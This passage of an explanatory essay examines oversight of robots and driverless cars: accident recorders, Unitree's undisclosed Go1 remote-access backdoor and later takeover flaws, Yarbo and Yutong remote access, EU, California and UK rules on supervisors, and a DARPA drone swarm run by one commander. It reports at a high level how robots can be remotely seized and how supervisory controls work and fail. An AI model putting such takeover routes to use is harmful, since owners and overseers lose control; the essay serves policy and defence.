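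Cars already carry recorders, but the rules leave gaps in what they must record. An ordinary event data recorder saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, when it detects a crash. A robotaxi that merely stops in a fast lane may not trigger it. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, requires a time-stamped log of events such as switching the system on or starting an emergency manoeuvre, but not the images or reasoning behind the system's decisions.

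California requires driverless cars to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. In the Cruise case, the dragging came after the collision, so a recorder that saved only the legal minimum would have missed it.

China requires cars with automated driving to have a recorder that investigators can use to reconstruct an accident. *China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026), an article on the car site Paul Tan, reports that the national standard for these recorders took effect in January 2026, three months before the Wuhan stoppage. Even if the stopped cars had such recorders, the public still doesn't know what went wrong.

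Explaining a stoppage like the one in Wuhan would require a recorder that logs the supervisor's actions as well as the car's movements. Each of the possible causes below would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | What the car's log would contain | What to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lost connection | Messages from the servers end, then the car orders its own stop | What a car does without a connection |
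| Mistaken central command | A stop order arrives over a working connection | Who or what can stop many cars at once |
| Faulty software or map update | Errors begin after a new version is installed | The update and the way it is released |
| Oversensitive safety check | The check reports a fault while other readings are normal | The threshold for stopping |

The recorder therefore needs to store the primary controller's proposed command, the supervisor's reason for intervening, the command that reached the motors, and the time of each. It also needs to store the state of the connection, the software and map versions, and any change to the supervisor's settings. When a person helps, the recorder should also store the query the car sent, the images on the person's screen, and the person's answer.

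If the fault began in the servers, a car's recorder might show only that messages had stopped arriving. An investigator could then establish that 100 cars had lost contact but not why. Central systems therefore also need to record the commands they sent, which cars received them and who approved them.

A continuous log of decisions needn't be large. If a car stores 20 entries a second and each takes 500 bytes, an hour of driving fills 36 megabytes. Video takes far more space, so the recorder could keep overwriting old footage and preserve it only after a collision, an override, a lost connection or an SOS call. The recorder should then keep running until someone has dealt with the incident, rather than stop after a fixed number of seconds.

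### Who may read the record

Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data on a car's event data recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee. The law was meant to protect private motorists, but a robotaxi's owner is usually its operator, so the recorder can be much less independent of the operator than it sounds. Courts and federal safety investigators can get access to the data, but an injured pedestrian or a city fire department has no general right to see them.

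China is also considering a bill that would make the manufacturer or importer of a driverless car responsible for handling traffic violations committed while the car was driving itself, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026). The draft doesn't specify how police would get the car's data, according to 24tv.ua's *Впервые в мире*. If police have to ask the manufacturer for the data, they will depend on the company they are investigating.

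A better arrangement would let a safety investigator copy the record personally after a serious incident, without the operator's permission. Passengers and injured people could request the part that concerns them. The operator would keep its own copy so it could start fixing the fault at once. If the DMV had been able to download the Cruise footage itself, a bad internet connection in a meeting would not have mattered.

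The operator could still tamper with a recorder that it installs and maintains. To guard against this, the recorder could compute a digital fingerprint of each stretch of data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and send it to an outside body with the start and end times. The outside body would learn nothing about the contents from the fingerprint. But if the operator later handed over a video that ended too early, the investigator would know that a longer one existed. This wouldn't help if somebody had programmed the recorder to store false information, so an outsider would also have to inspect the recorder.

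Privacy is the strongest objection to wider access. A robotaxi's cameras film bystanders without their consent, and its location history can reveal where passengers live, work or see a doctor. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) describes how demonstrators in Los Angeles burned at least six Waymo cars in June 2025, as activists claimed that the company shared camera footage with the police. Whether or not the claim was true, such fears would be more reasonable if any police officer could search a robotaxi's recorder. Investigators can answer many questions from the decision log alone, so access to video should be limited to a specific incident and a limited period.

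Detailed logs could also help a competitor work out how a car weighs risks. Confidentiality rules and penalties for leaks could protect these trade secrets, as they could Waymo's figures on remote assistance, while letting an investigator read the logs. Investigators could publish the cause of a failure and how it was fixed without releasing the software or the full log.

Even when the authorities have good access, others may not get an explanation. The authorities in Wuhan may know exactly why the cars stopped, but other cities that license Apollo Go and companies that rely on similar servers have no published findings to check their own systems against. A recorder law should set a deadline for investigators to publish the cause of a fleet-wide failure, and require interim findings if they need more time.

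## Unitree's hidden remote-access channel

Baidu and Cruise ran the robotaxis they controlled, but a manufacturer can also keep control of robots it has sold, and the buyers may not know. In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre showed that this was true of the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree.

### How a maker can reach a robot it has sold

With remote access, an engineer in another country can log in to a robot's computer and, given enough permissions, read its files, view its cameras or drive it. Manufacturers want this so they can diagnose a fault without sending anyone. When Makris later complained about the remote access built into Yarbo's robotic lawnmowers, the company at first defended it as a deliberate way to give customers prompt help, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*.

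A cloud account links the owner's phone to the robot through the maker's servers. This lets the owner check on the robot from work and lets the maker spot a failing part early. But if commands have to pass through those servers, the maker can block them, and a server failure can leave the owner unable to use the robot.

Software updates have the widest effect because they can replace the primary controller, the supervisor and the program that keeps the log. Waymo used an update to correct its school-bus fault across its whole fleet. An update could just as easily insert the minus sign that made Vanderelst and Winfield's robot work against its player.

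### The service on the Go1

Whenever a Go1 started up, it launched a remote-access service run by another company. The service could open a connection through the firewall of whatever network the robot was on. CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1* reports that all three versions had it, from the $2,500 Air to the $8,500 research edition. Unitree didn't document the service or give owners a chance to accept or refuse it, according to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by AHA!, a group of security specialists in Austin, Texas.

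The flaw has an entry in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a copy of that entry published by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes an "undocumented backdoor" that can give complete remote control to the manufacturer and anyone else with the right key. It rates the flaw 6.6 out of 10, or medium. In its own provisional rating, AHA! judged the possible harm high but lowered the score because an outsider would have trouble getting in. Unitree already had the key, so the score is a poor guide to the manufacturer's own power over the robots.

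Makris and Finisterre found the service while tinkering with their own Go1s, and tested it on each other's. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, anyone who found a public web interface could look up the robots' locations and, if a robot was online, view its cameras without logging in. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point. An intruder could also have used a robot to get into the rest of its owner's network. The researchers didn't establish whether anyone had done any of this.

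Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the management key for the service, that it had shut the service down and that its newer models were unaffected. It called such services a common feature of robots. The reply explains how outsiders could get in, but not why Unitree hadn't told owners about the service.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, called the backdoor an intentional breach of national security. But Makris, one of the researchers, told Axios that they couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to spy on customers or whether the backdoor was just "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". Their caution seems right, because an undocumented support tool can look the same from outside as one hidden on purpose.

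### Who could have stepped in

Two days after the researchers published their findings, Unitree revoked the key, which closed that route into every Go1 at once. Warning owners one by one would have taken much longer. But the service was still on the robots, and AHA! pointed out that Unitree could reopen the channel by issuing another key. AHA! advised owners to disable the service on the robot itself.

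| | Power over a Go1 | Main limit on that power |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree | Full remote control, and the power to issue or revoke keys | None that owners knew about |
| Intruder with the key | Full remote control | Unitree could revoke the key |
| Owner | Could disable the service | Had to know about it and be able to work on the robot's computer |
| Public authorities | Could warn owners and investigate | Depended on someone reporting the service |

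heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover* reports that the first public warning came in December 2023, when a researcher posted about the suspected backdoor on social media. Unitree withdrew the key nearly 16 months later, only after a full technical report. The catalogue entry and Moolenaar's inquiry also followed that report, so in effect two owners did the audit by taking their own robots apart.

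Owners couldn't check who had used the channel in the past, because they had no reason to log a connection they didn't know about. If anyone kept records of who had connected, it was probably Unitree or the company that ran the service.

Yarbo's customers had even less control over their robots. In 2026, Makris gained access to the company's systems and could view data from about 11,000 robots, as Sims reports in *Your Yarbo lawnmower is a backdoor into your Wi-Fi network*. If an owner removed the remote access, the next software update restored it. Makris could also restart a mower after its owner had used the emergency stop, so someone on another continent could override an owner standing next to the mower.

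In a public statement, Yarbo (2026) accepted his main technical findings. It said that restoring deleted files was meant to protect the robot from accidental damage. The case gives some support to Unitree's claim that hidden support channels are common in the industry, though being common hardly justifies them.

### Later findings on newer models

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed a different flaw in Unitree's newer robots, affecting the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Someone within wireless range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Makris warned that an intruder might also block future updates without the owner knowing. Unitree could then no longer repair the robot remotely. He was particularly worried about a Go2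 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after they made their findings public, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. One security specialist advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and keep Bluetooth off until then.

Unitree also receives data from the G1 when the robot works as designed. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, report that the G1 sends sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) places the servers in China and adds that the program that manages updates can also receive commands.

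Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also call the G1's security design the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot, but good protection against intruders doesn't limit what the manufacturer collects. Mayoral-Vilches founded a robot-security company, and the paper argues for AI-powered defences, so a check by a laboratory with no commercial interest would be useful.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes another weakness, in how Unitree protects updates to its firmware, the software built into the robot. An outsider could alter an update, and the robot might still trust it. The weakness appeared to affect every model Unitree was offering in February 2026 and was rated 7.8, or high. It was serious, but no takeover had been demonstrated, since there was no publicly known way at that time to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner noticing.

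In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two more serious flaws in the research version of the G1. Unitree paid him a $5,000 reward and released its first updates, according to Fakti.bg's *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a "machine uprising"*. This was a much better response than the researchers got in 2023. But SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) notes that on the day of the disclosure nobody had publicly verified a fixed version, so owners couldn't tell which version to install.

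### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo region, tested its supplier's remote access before anything had gone wrong. It took two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals couldn't reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Both buses have human drivers, but a manufacturer's remote access raises the same questions for them as it does for a robot.

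Yutong could access the battery and power supply controls through a mobile connection, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. In theory, the company could stop a bus or make it unusable. It could not drive the bus, and the cameras had no internet connection. Thubron (2025) notes in *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* that Ruter reported no evidence that Yutong had ever tried to interfere.

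The power to stop one bus is much weaker than the full control Unitree had over a Go1. But a fleet stopping at once could be as disruptive as the robotaxi failure in Wuhan, especially in a crisis. Roughly a quarter of the buses in Helsinki's regional network are Yutongs, and the authorities plan to use the network's buses for evacuations, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*.

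Ruter's engineers found only one route from outside to the Yutong bus's critical functions, which made the bus easy to isolate. Electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that the systems also weren't concealed as one would expect a deliberate backdoor to be. Ruter began developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached a bus. The VDL bus had no such route, but it also couldn't receive wireless updates.

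The Straits Times' *China's bus giant Yutong wants to win the world over* reports that Yutong insists a remote shutdown is technically impossible. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, reports that a British investigation agreed with Ruter that it is possible. Yutong points to its high marks in a September 2026 review by the accountancy firm EY for Movia, Copenhagen's public transport company. Those marks don't settle whether a remote shutdown is possible, because a maker can protect a connection well against hackers and still be able to use it.

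EY found that the risks were real but manageable, and it found no evidence that Asian makers had lower standards in general, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026). Banning one country's buses would therefore leave much of the problem in place. Avoiding Chinese electric buses would also cost Movia an extra 13 to 26 million kroner a year, by its own calculation.

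### What each remedy costs

The easiest remedy is for makers to document every remote channel, including what it can do and who can use it. EY recommends more openness about remote access and updates. A published list might help attackers choose a target, but secrecy didn't protect the Go1. A bigger weakness is that documentation doesn't reduce the maker's power over the robot. It mainly helps owners who can block a channel or buy another robot.

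Owner-held keys would limit that power. Yarbo promised that its engineers would need the user's authorization before connecting and that it would log each connection. In TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers?*, the journalist Sean Hollister objects that the company still keeps an internal backdoor. Whether he is right depends on where the authorization is checked. If Yarbo's server checks it, Yarbo could skip that step. If the robot requires a key that only the owner holds, the company can't connect without the owner unless it first sends an update that removes the check.

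An owner who loses the key may lose access to support, and a robot that breaks down at night has to wait until the owner wakes up. A company with 300 robots has to choose between one key, which a thief could use on all of them, and 300 keys to look after. Yarbo's robots once shared a password, so someone who broke into one could get into the rest. Each robot now has its own credentials for connecting to Yarbo's servers.

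A local off switch for the connection is simpler. On a bus, it can mean removing the SIM card. Some Finnish bus companies have already disconnected their Yutong buses, but they lost remote diagnostics, and warranty repairs may suffer. Yarbo told its customers that staying offline wouldn't affect their warranty, a promise other makers could copy at little cost. Staying offline protects owners from the maker's mistakes but also blocks its fixes, so Yarbo had to ask offline owners to reconnect briefly to get the security fix.

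The switch has to work on the hardware, because software that can turn a connection off can also turn it back on. An emergency stop likewise has to cut power to the motors directly so that no remote command can restart the mower, though somebody then has to walk over and reset it.

The robot could require two digital signatures on each update to protect its owner from a bad one that arrives while the robot is connected, which neither keys nor switches can do. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the robot uses a matching public key to confirm that nobody has altered it. The public key can't create a signature, so an attacker who copied everything on the robot still couldn't forge one. The maker's signature alone would address the weakness in Unitree's updates. Requiring a second signature, from the owner or an independent tester, would prevent the maker from installing an update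 without their approval.

British bus companies already have something similar. Yutong's UK dealer, Pelican, controls the software updates and installs them only during a visit, according to routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). England has about 600 Yutong buses, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), so updating them all would take about 600 visits. A dealer also depends on the manufacturer for business, so it is a weaker check than an independent laboratory would be.

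A second signature adds little protection unless the signer can understand the update. Ruter may be able to pay for that expertise, but the buyer of a $2,500 robot dog can't. One laboratory could sign for every owner of a model, but if it closed or made a mistake, it would hold up repairs for all of them. Even a smooth week-long review would have stretched Waymo's 12-day school-bus correction to 19 days, while the cars kept driving with the fault.

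In urgent cases, the maker could be allowed to send an update on its own if the update only restricts what the robot does, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from roads at risk of flooding. This exception is reasonable for a robot dog, which is usually harmless when it isn't moving. For a city's buses, though, it would give the manufacturer back the power to stop the whole fleet.

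## Laws that define what a supervisor may do

Unitree's hidden channel gave the company full control of any Go1 it could reach, without any owner's consent. From 2027, European law will limit the orders a remote supervisor may give to many working machines. California's rules for driverless cars give police and fire crews some power over a company's fleet. British law will make a licensed operator responsible for each driverless journey.

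### The supervisory function in EU law

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 assumed that a moving machine had a driver or operator. Its replacement, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, adds rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can perform its essential safety functions in its working area without constant interaction with an operator. The rules apply from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks.

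In the regulation, a supervisor is always a person. The "supervisory function" is the remote link through which this person receives information and alerts from the machine and sends it orders. This function may "only allow actions to stop and to start remotely the machinery", or to move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area directly or indirectly, which presumably includes by camera. The machine's protective devices, such as its obstacle detectors, must also be working.

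The machine must keep performing its safety functions by itself even while it carries out a remote order, so a remote start shouldn't be able to send a robot into somebody in front of it. This fits the earlier braking example, in which a supervisor with a half-second reaction time was too slow to prevent a collision.

The regulation also addresses part of Bainbridge's problem. It directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and doesn't require the supervisor to watch all the time. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangers that require intervention and provide a complete and accurate view of what it is doing. This helps a supervisor who has just looked up from other work, but it doesn't give them practice.

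Many robots fall outside these rules. The regulation excludes cars, weapons, machines specially designed for the military or police, and farm tractors that come under the EU's separate tractor law. A small weeding robot would normally be covered, while a driverless version of an ordinary tractor might not be.

### Orders for a weeding robot

Suppose a farmer supervises a robot from the farmhouse while it weeds carrots two fields away. The regulation is fairly clear about most of the orders the farmer might want to send.

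| Remote order | Allowed through the supervisory function? |
|---|---|
| Stop | Yes |
| Start again after a look at the cameras | Yes |
| Go to the parking place at the edge of the field | Yes, if the robot is safe there |
| Steer between the rows by joystick | No |
| Ignore the obstacle detector and push through tall weeds | No |
| Restart while the emergency stop on the robot is engaged | No |

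The rule in the last row would prohibit remote restarts like the one Makris managed on Yarbo's mowers. Under the regulation, an emergency stop stays in force until somebody deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine.

The ban on steering has a large gap, because a maker can add a separate remote-control mode. In that mode, the person with the joystick counts as a driver, and the robot must stop if the control signal is lost. The regulation doesn't forbid putting both modes on one tablet. Someone who stole the tablet might be able to steer the robot, so the maker would need to protect the remote-control mode with a separate key or login.

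It is less clear whether the farmer may tell the robot to skip a wet corner of the field. That order isn't on the list, but a maker could argue that it is part of planning the work, which is a different activity from supervising it.

The requirement to see the machine applies to every permitted action, including stopping. Read literally, it means a farmer whose camera is blocked by fog may not send the robot a stop order. The robot must then protect people without the farmer's help, but it would be safer to let a human supervisor stop a field robot at any time.

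### When the farm robot loses its link

Under the regulation, a machine "shall not be able to operate" if its supervisory function isn't active. This seems to mean that a weeding robot has to stop when it loses its link, whereas a Waymo car keeps driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. Stopping is sensible in a field but less so halfway across a public road, and the regulation separately requires that a lost connection never create a hazard. A maker could satisfy both rules by having the robot check its connection before it crosses a road and by keeping it off roads where coverage is poor. Under China's new mandatory standard for automated driving, cars handle a lost connection by themselves, as Waymo's do.

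The EU regulation doesn't specify how long a link must be silent before it counts as lost. With a ten-second limit, a robot moving at one metre per second could travel ten metres before it stopped, relying on its own detectors to avoid people. A one-second limit would cut that to one metre, but the robot might stop at every gap in rural mobile coverage.

When the connection returns, the robot must not start unexpectedly. It may resume by itself only if that creates no hazard. Without this exception, if a storm cut the links to a contractor's 300 robots, someone would have to check each one before restarting it. If one person did this at a minute per robot, the last would start about five hours after the first.

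### Records that few people may read

The European Union rules require machines to be able to keep a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software installed after sale, for five years after each upload. If a machine's behaviour can evolve, it must also record how its software-based safety systems make decisions and keep those data for a year. Both records serve only to show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine complies with the regulation. These provisions do not give an injured farm worker the right to read them.

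The five-year log may also not record the human supervisor's actions. Elsewhere, the regulation uses "intervention" for changes to software or hardware, so it is uncertain whether a remote start counts as one. A maker might log every update but have no record of who restarted the robot on the day of an accident.

The short list of permitted orders doesn't limit software updates. The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not, and must be able to show which safety software it is running. That would have helped the Go1's owners notice tampering. But the maker could still replace the program that decides how the robot moves, so the regulation restricts the farmer supervising the robot more tightly than it restricts the maker.

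### The AI Act's broader idea of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions and stop it safely. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, which goes well beyond the Machinery Regulation's list.

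Article 14 of the AI Act will apply directly to fewer robots than lawmakers first planned. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into a part of the Act's annex where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. In IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, Kai Zenner, who advises a German member of the European Parliament, described the deal as "removing machinery products largely from the law's scope". The European Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those in the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of the supervisory function.

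The Commission will have to decide how the two ideas of oversight fit together. Suppose the weeding robot mistakes a scarecrow for a person and stops. A power to override its output would let the farmer tell it to carry on, but the Machinery Regulation leaves that safety decision to the robot. At best, the override would save the farmer a walk across two fields, but it could kill someone if the "scarecrow" is a worker standing still. Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, so the Commission could reasonably settle for a power to stop the robot.

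The amendment also narrows which AI systems count as safety components. A program that detects people would count, because people could be hurt if it failed, but one that only tells weeds from carrots probably wouldn't.

Where Article 14 does apply directly, it has two start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, which could include a patrol robot that identifies passers-by by their faces.
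- 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as surgical robots.

Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match from the patrol robot before anyone acts on it.

### California lets emergency crews give orders

In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the state's utilities commission to refuse Waymo permission for a citywide commercial service. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, the authority cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. It thought most such stops went unreported because they happened late at night. The legislature passed a law in 2024 in response to the city's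 public safety officials, and the DMV adopted detailed rules on 28 April 2026.

The rules distinguish remote drivers, who teleoperate a car, from remote assistants, who advise it or give it a new goal. Both must be able to immobilise the car, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. The power to stop a car is a significant addition for agents like Waymo's, whose job was to advise.

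Remote staff need a valid driving licence, but the DMV told the Assembly committee that a foreign one is enough. Companies can therefore keep using staff abroad, despite objections from Senator Markey's office. Remote drivers of heavy trucks may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. The rules set no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles, although tired remote drivers are dangerous in lighter vehicles too.

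Emergency crews also get direct access to the company. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* dates these provisions to 1 July 2026. Under the new rules, remote staff who know the car's situation must answer a dedicated telephone line within 30 seconds, and first responders beside a car must be able to reach them just as quickly through a voice link. During the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes.

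The 30-second deadline applies to answering the call, not to moving the car, so a company could meet it with a well-staffed telephone line and still lack the people to clear 50 blocked junctions.

Local emergency officials can also order a whole fleet out of an area. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the order. The deadline seems to apply to the company's instruction rather than to the last car's exit, which might be impossible in that time in a traffic jam. With this rule, the mayor would no longer need to phone Waymo's chief executive to get its cars away from a fire.

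### What California's regulator will learn

Companies must now report what the rules call "vehicle immobilizations", including how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time. These reports could help a regulator recognise a common-cause failure.

But a stop counts only if the car can't continue and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely. A car that blocks a street for eight minutes while it waits for a remote assistant, then drives off by itself, doesn't seem to qualify. Of the nearly 1,600 long stops during the power cut, only 63 are known to have ended with someone retrieving the car by hand. If the company's remote staff never drove any of the other cars, the reports could leave out most of that evening's stops. The DMV could close this gap by also requiring reports of any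 stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane.

Police can issue a company a "notice of noncompliance" when one of its cars appears to break a traffic law. These notices start on 1 July 2026, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) by the law firm Covington. The company has 72 hours to pass the notice to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The DMV can then request video and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

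The California State Assembly briefing points out that police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, and that it is unclear how an officer could check that the notice arrived. The regulator therefore depends on the company to report its own violation, as it depended on Cruise to describe the dragging. Having police send a copy directly to the DMV would be a simple fix.

The notices carry no set penalty either. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a large company, and that keeping count of notices may be enough to change its behaviour. He is more concerned with what happens after a notice. The DMV has stronger measures than notices. It could once only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50 per cent cut in Cruise's fleet. It can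 now order a smaller fleet, shorter hours, a human driver in the car or a ban on certain roads, the kind of restriction it later placed on Waymo's freeway driving.

### Britain's licensed operators

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for overseeing each journey that has no human driver on board to take over, which means detecting problems and responding to them. A different company, usually the maker or software developer, is responsible for how the car drives. After an accident, neither company can escape responsibility simply by blaming a remote worker who gave a wrong answer.

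The Act leaves the details of operator licensing, including how many staff an operator needs, to later regulations. In 2025, the government said it aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Until those regulations exist, the Act gives little idea of what a remote worker may order a car to do or how quickly anyone must answer.

The law is stronger on investigation. The government can appoint inspectors to find out why an incident happened without assigning blame, and they have legal powers to obtain evidence. Giving regulators false safety information, or withholding safety information from them, can be a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody is killed or seriously injured.

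### The legal powers compared

| Law | Who may intervene | By which command | How quickly | What is recorded | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Human supervisor | Stop, start, move to a safe position | No time set, but the machine can't run without the supervisory function | Software changes for five years, and some safety decisions for one | National authorities, on a reasoned request |
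| California's 2026 rules | Remote staff, emergency officials and the DMV | Staff can advise or stop a car, and remote drivers can steer it. Officials can clear an area. The DMV can restrict the fleet. | 30 seconds to answer officials, two minutes to pass on an order to leave | Crashes, immobilisations, system failures and mileage | The DMV |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Licensed operator | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Set mainly by regulations and permit conditions | Regulators and inspectors |
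| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Person assigned to oversee the system | Override or reverse an output, or stop the system | No time set | Event logs, under other articles, for at least six months | The companies that make and use the system, and authorities on request |

None of these laws directly caps the number of robots per human supervisor. The Machinery Regulation comes closest, because a supervisor who needs a complete and accurate view of a machine before acting can't properly handle hundreds of alerts at once. California's 30-second rule gives companies some reason to employ enough staff, but it covers only calls from emergency officials, so a car's own request for help can still wait in the queue.

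### A stuck robot and a stolen password

The narrow powers that the Machinery Regulation gives a supervisor work well against misuse. If a criminal stole the password of the contractor with 300 weeding robots, the thief could use a lawful supervisory function to stop every robot or send them all to their parking places, which might ruin a week's work. But the thief couldn't steer a robot at a worker, and each robot's own detectors would still be operating.

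The same limits can leave a robot stuck. If mud covers its obstacle detector while it is blocking a farm track, a protective device is no longer working, so nobody may use the supervisory function to move it and someone has to go there. If the contractor is 40 minutes away and an ambulance needs the track, the delay is serious. With a remote joystick, a supervisor could move the robot in a minute or two, but allowing this for all 300 robots would make the stolen password much more dangerous.

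California's rules suggest a better compromise than either of these two designs. They require companies to give first responders access to a car's manual override system, if it has one. A person standing beside a car can see what is around it and can move only one car at a time. A broad power that works only at the car therefore concentrates little control, while the same power in a control room could reach the whole fleet. A farm robot could have a similar control under a locked cover, with the key held by the farm and the local fire service. Thieves might break the lock on one robot, but they would have to break the locks on all 300 to control the whole fleet this way.

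The order to leave an area, by contrast, is a narrow command that reaches many cars. A forged order could send a fleet away from a neighbourhood or crowd it into the surrounding streets. Companies need a quick way to confirm that a message is genuine, and the public needs a record of who sent it and why. Without that record, an official could use an emergency power to keep robotaxis away from a protest, and nobody outside the company and the local government would know.

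Manufacturers' objections have been partly about timing. In February 2026, CEMA (2026), which represents European makers of farm machinery, joined other machinery groups in criticising a separate EU proposal on electronic declarations of conformity, in which makers certify that their products meet the law, because it would have given every sector but theirs a two-year transition. The complaint is reasonable, but it concerns paperwork and is not a reason to widen a supervisor's powers. Justifying wider powers would require evidence from the field, such as how often robots get stuck, how long they wait for help and whether a remote driver could have moved them safely.

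## One person commanding many military robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation does not cover machines built for the military, and armed forces mostly write their own rules about who may command a robot. In November 2021, at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, one person in a virtual-reality headset directed dozens of drones and small wheeled robots through a mock town. The exercise gives some idea of how many robots one person can command with enough help from software. That number matters politically because a leader with enough obedient robots might no longer need soldiers who could refuse an order.

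### A swarm in a mock town

The exercise was the last of six in OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Adams (2023) explains in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* that DARPA wanted to launch 250 air and ground vehicles from a small area, where they easily blocked one another.

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one of the two teams that took part. Its robots were small commercial machines costing about $750 to $3,900 each. On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 of them ready, plus at least 30 simulated vehicles that the commander controlled in the same way.

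The commander gave orders called tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software called the dispatcher picked nearby robots with the right equipment, unless the commander named particular ones. Each robot planned its own route, avoided obstacles and tried to free itself if another vehicle was in the way. When a drone's battery ran low, another drone could take over its task automatically. The team had written a mission plan in advance, and the commander could start a whole phase of it with one signal.

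Software also recognised the enemy, which DARPA had made easy by using printed square codes to represent fighters, civilians and bombs. A robot read a code with its camera and looked it up in a table, which triggered any required response. Nobody had to judge whether a person was a fighter or a civilian, a distinction that was a major problem for Arkin's ethical governor. The exercise therefore tested whether one person can move a swarm around a town, but it provides little evidence on whether one person can responsibly decide when a swarm should use force.

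### How hard the commanders worked

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mostly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates (about 3 per cent) were above the overload threshold.

The commander's workload sometimes rose well above the average. On 16 November, while visitors watched, the commander had to keep as many robots moving as possible, and 16 per cent of the workload estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the mobile network kept failing and the team was trying to get just 30 simulated vehicles to work. A commander's workload can evidently depend more on technical failures than on the number of robots.

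The headset had no eye tracker, so the team couldn't measure the commander's visual workload. They estimated it with a model of a person supervising a single drone, which probably understates the effort of following dozens. Stress may have had the opposite effect, raising the commanders' heart rates and therefore the workload estimates. The team tested only two commanders, both of whom had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week. A soldier with two weeks' training might do much worse.

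On 16 November the commander sent out 103 different vehicles, but only after the team had added 30 simulated ones and enemy markers had put many of the earlier ones out of action. Other people changed the drones' batteries, watched for safety hazards and passed on instructions about which buildings to search. IEEE Spectrum nevertheless describes the result as people managing more than 100 vehicles single-handedly. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that the developers of another OFFSET system took it to Fort Campbell to find out whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

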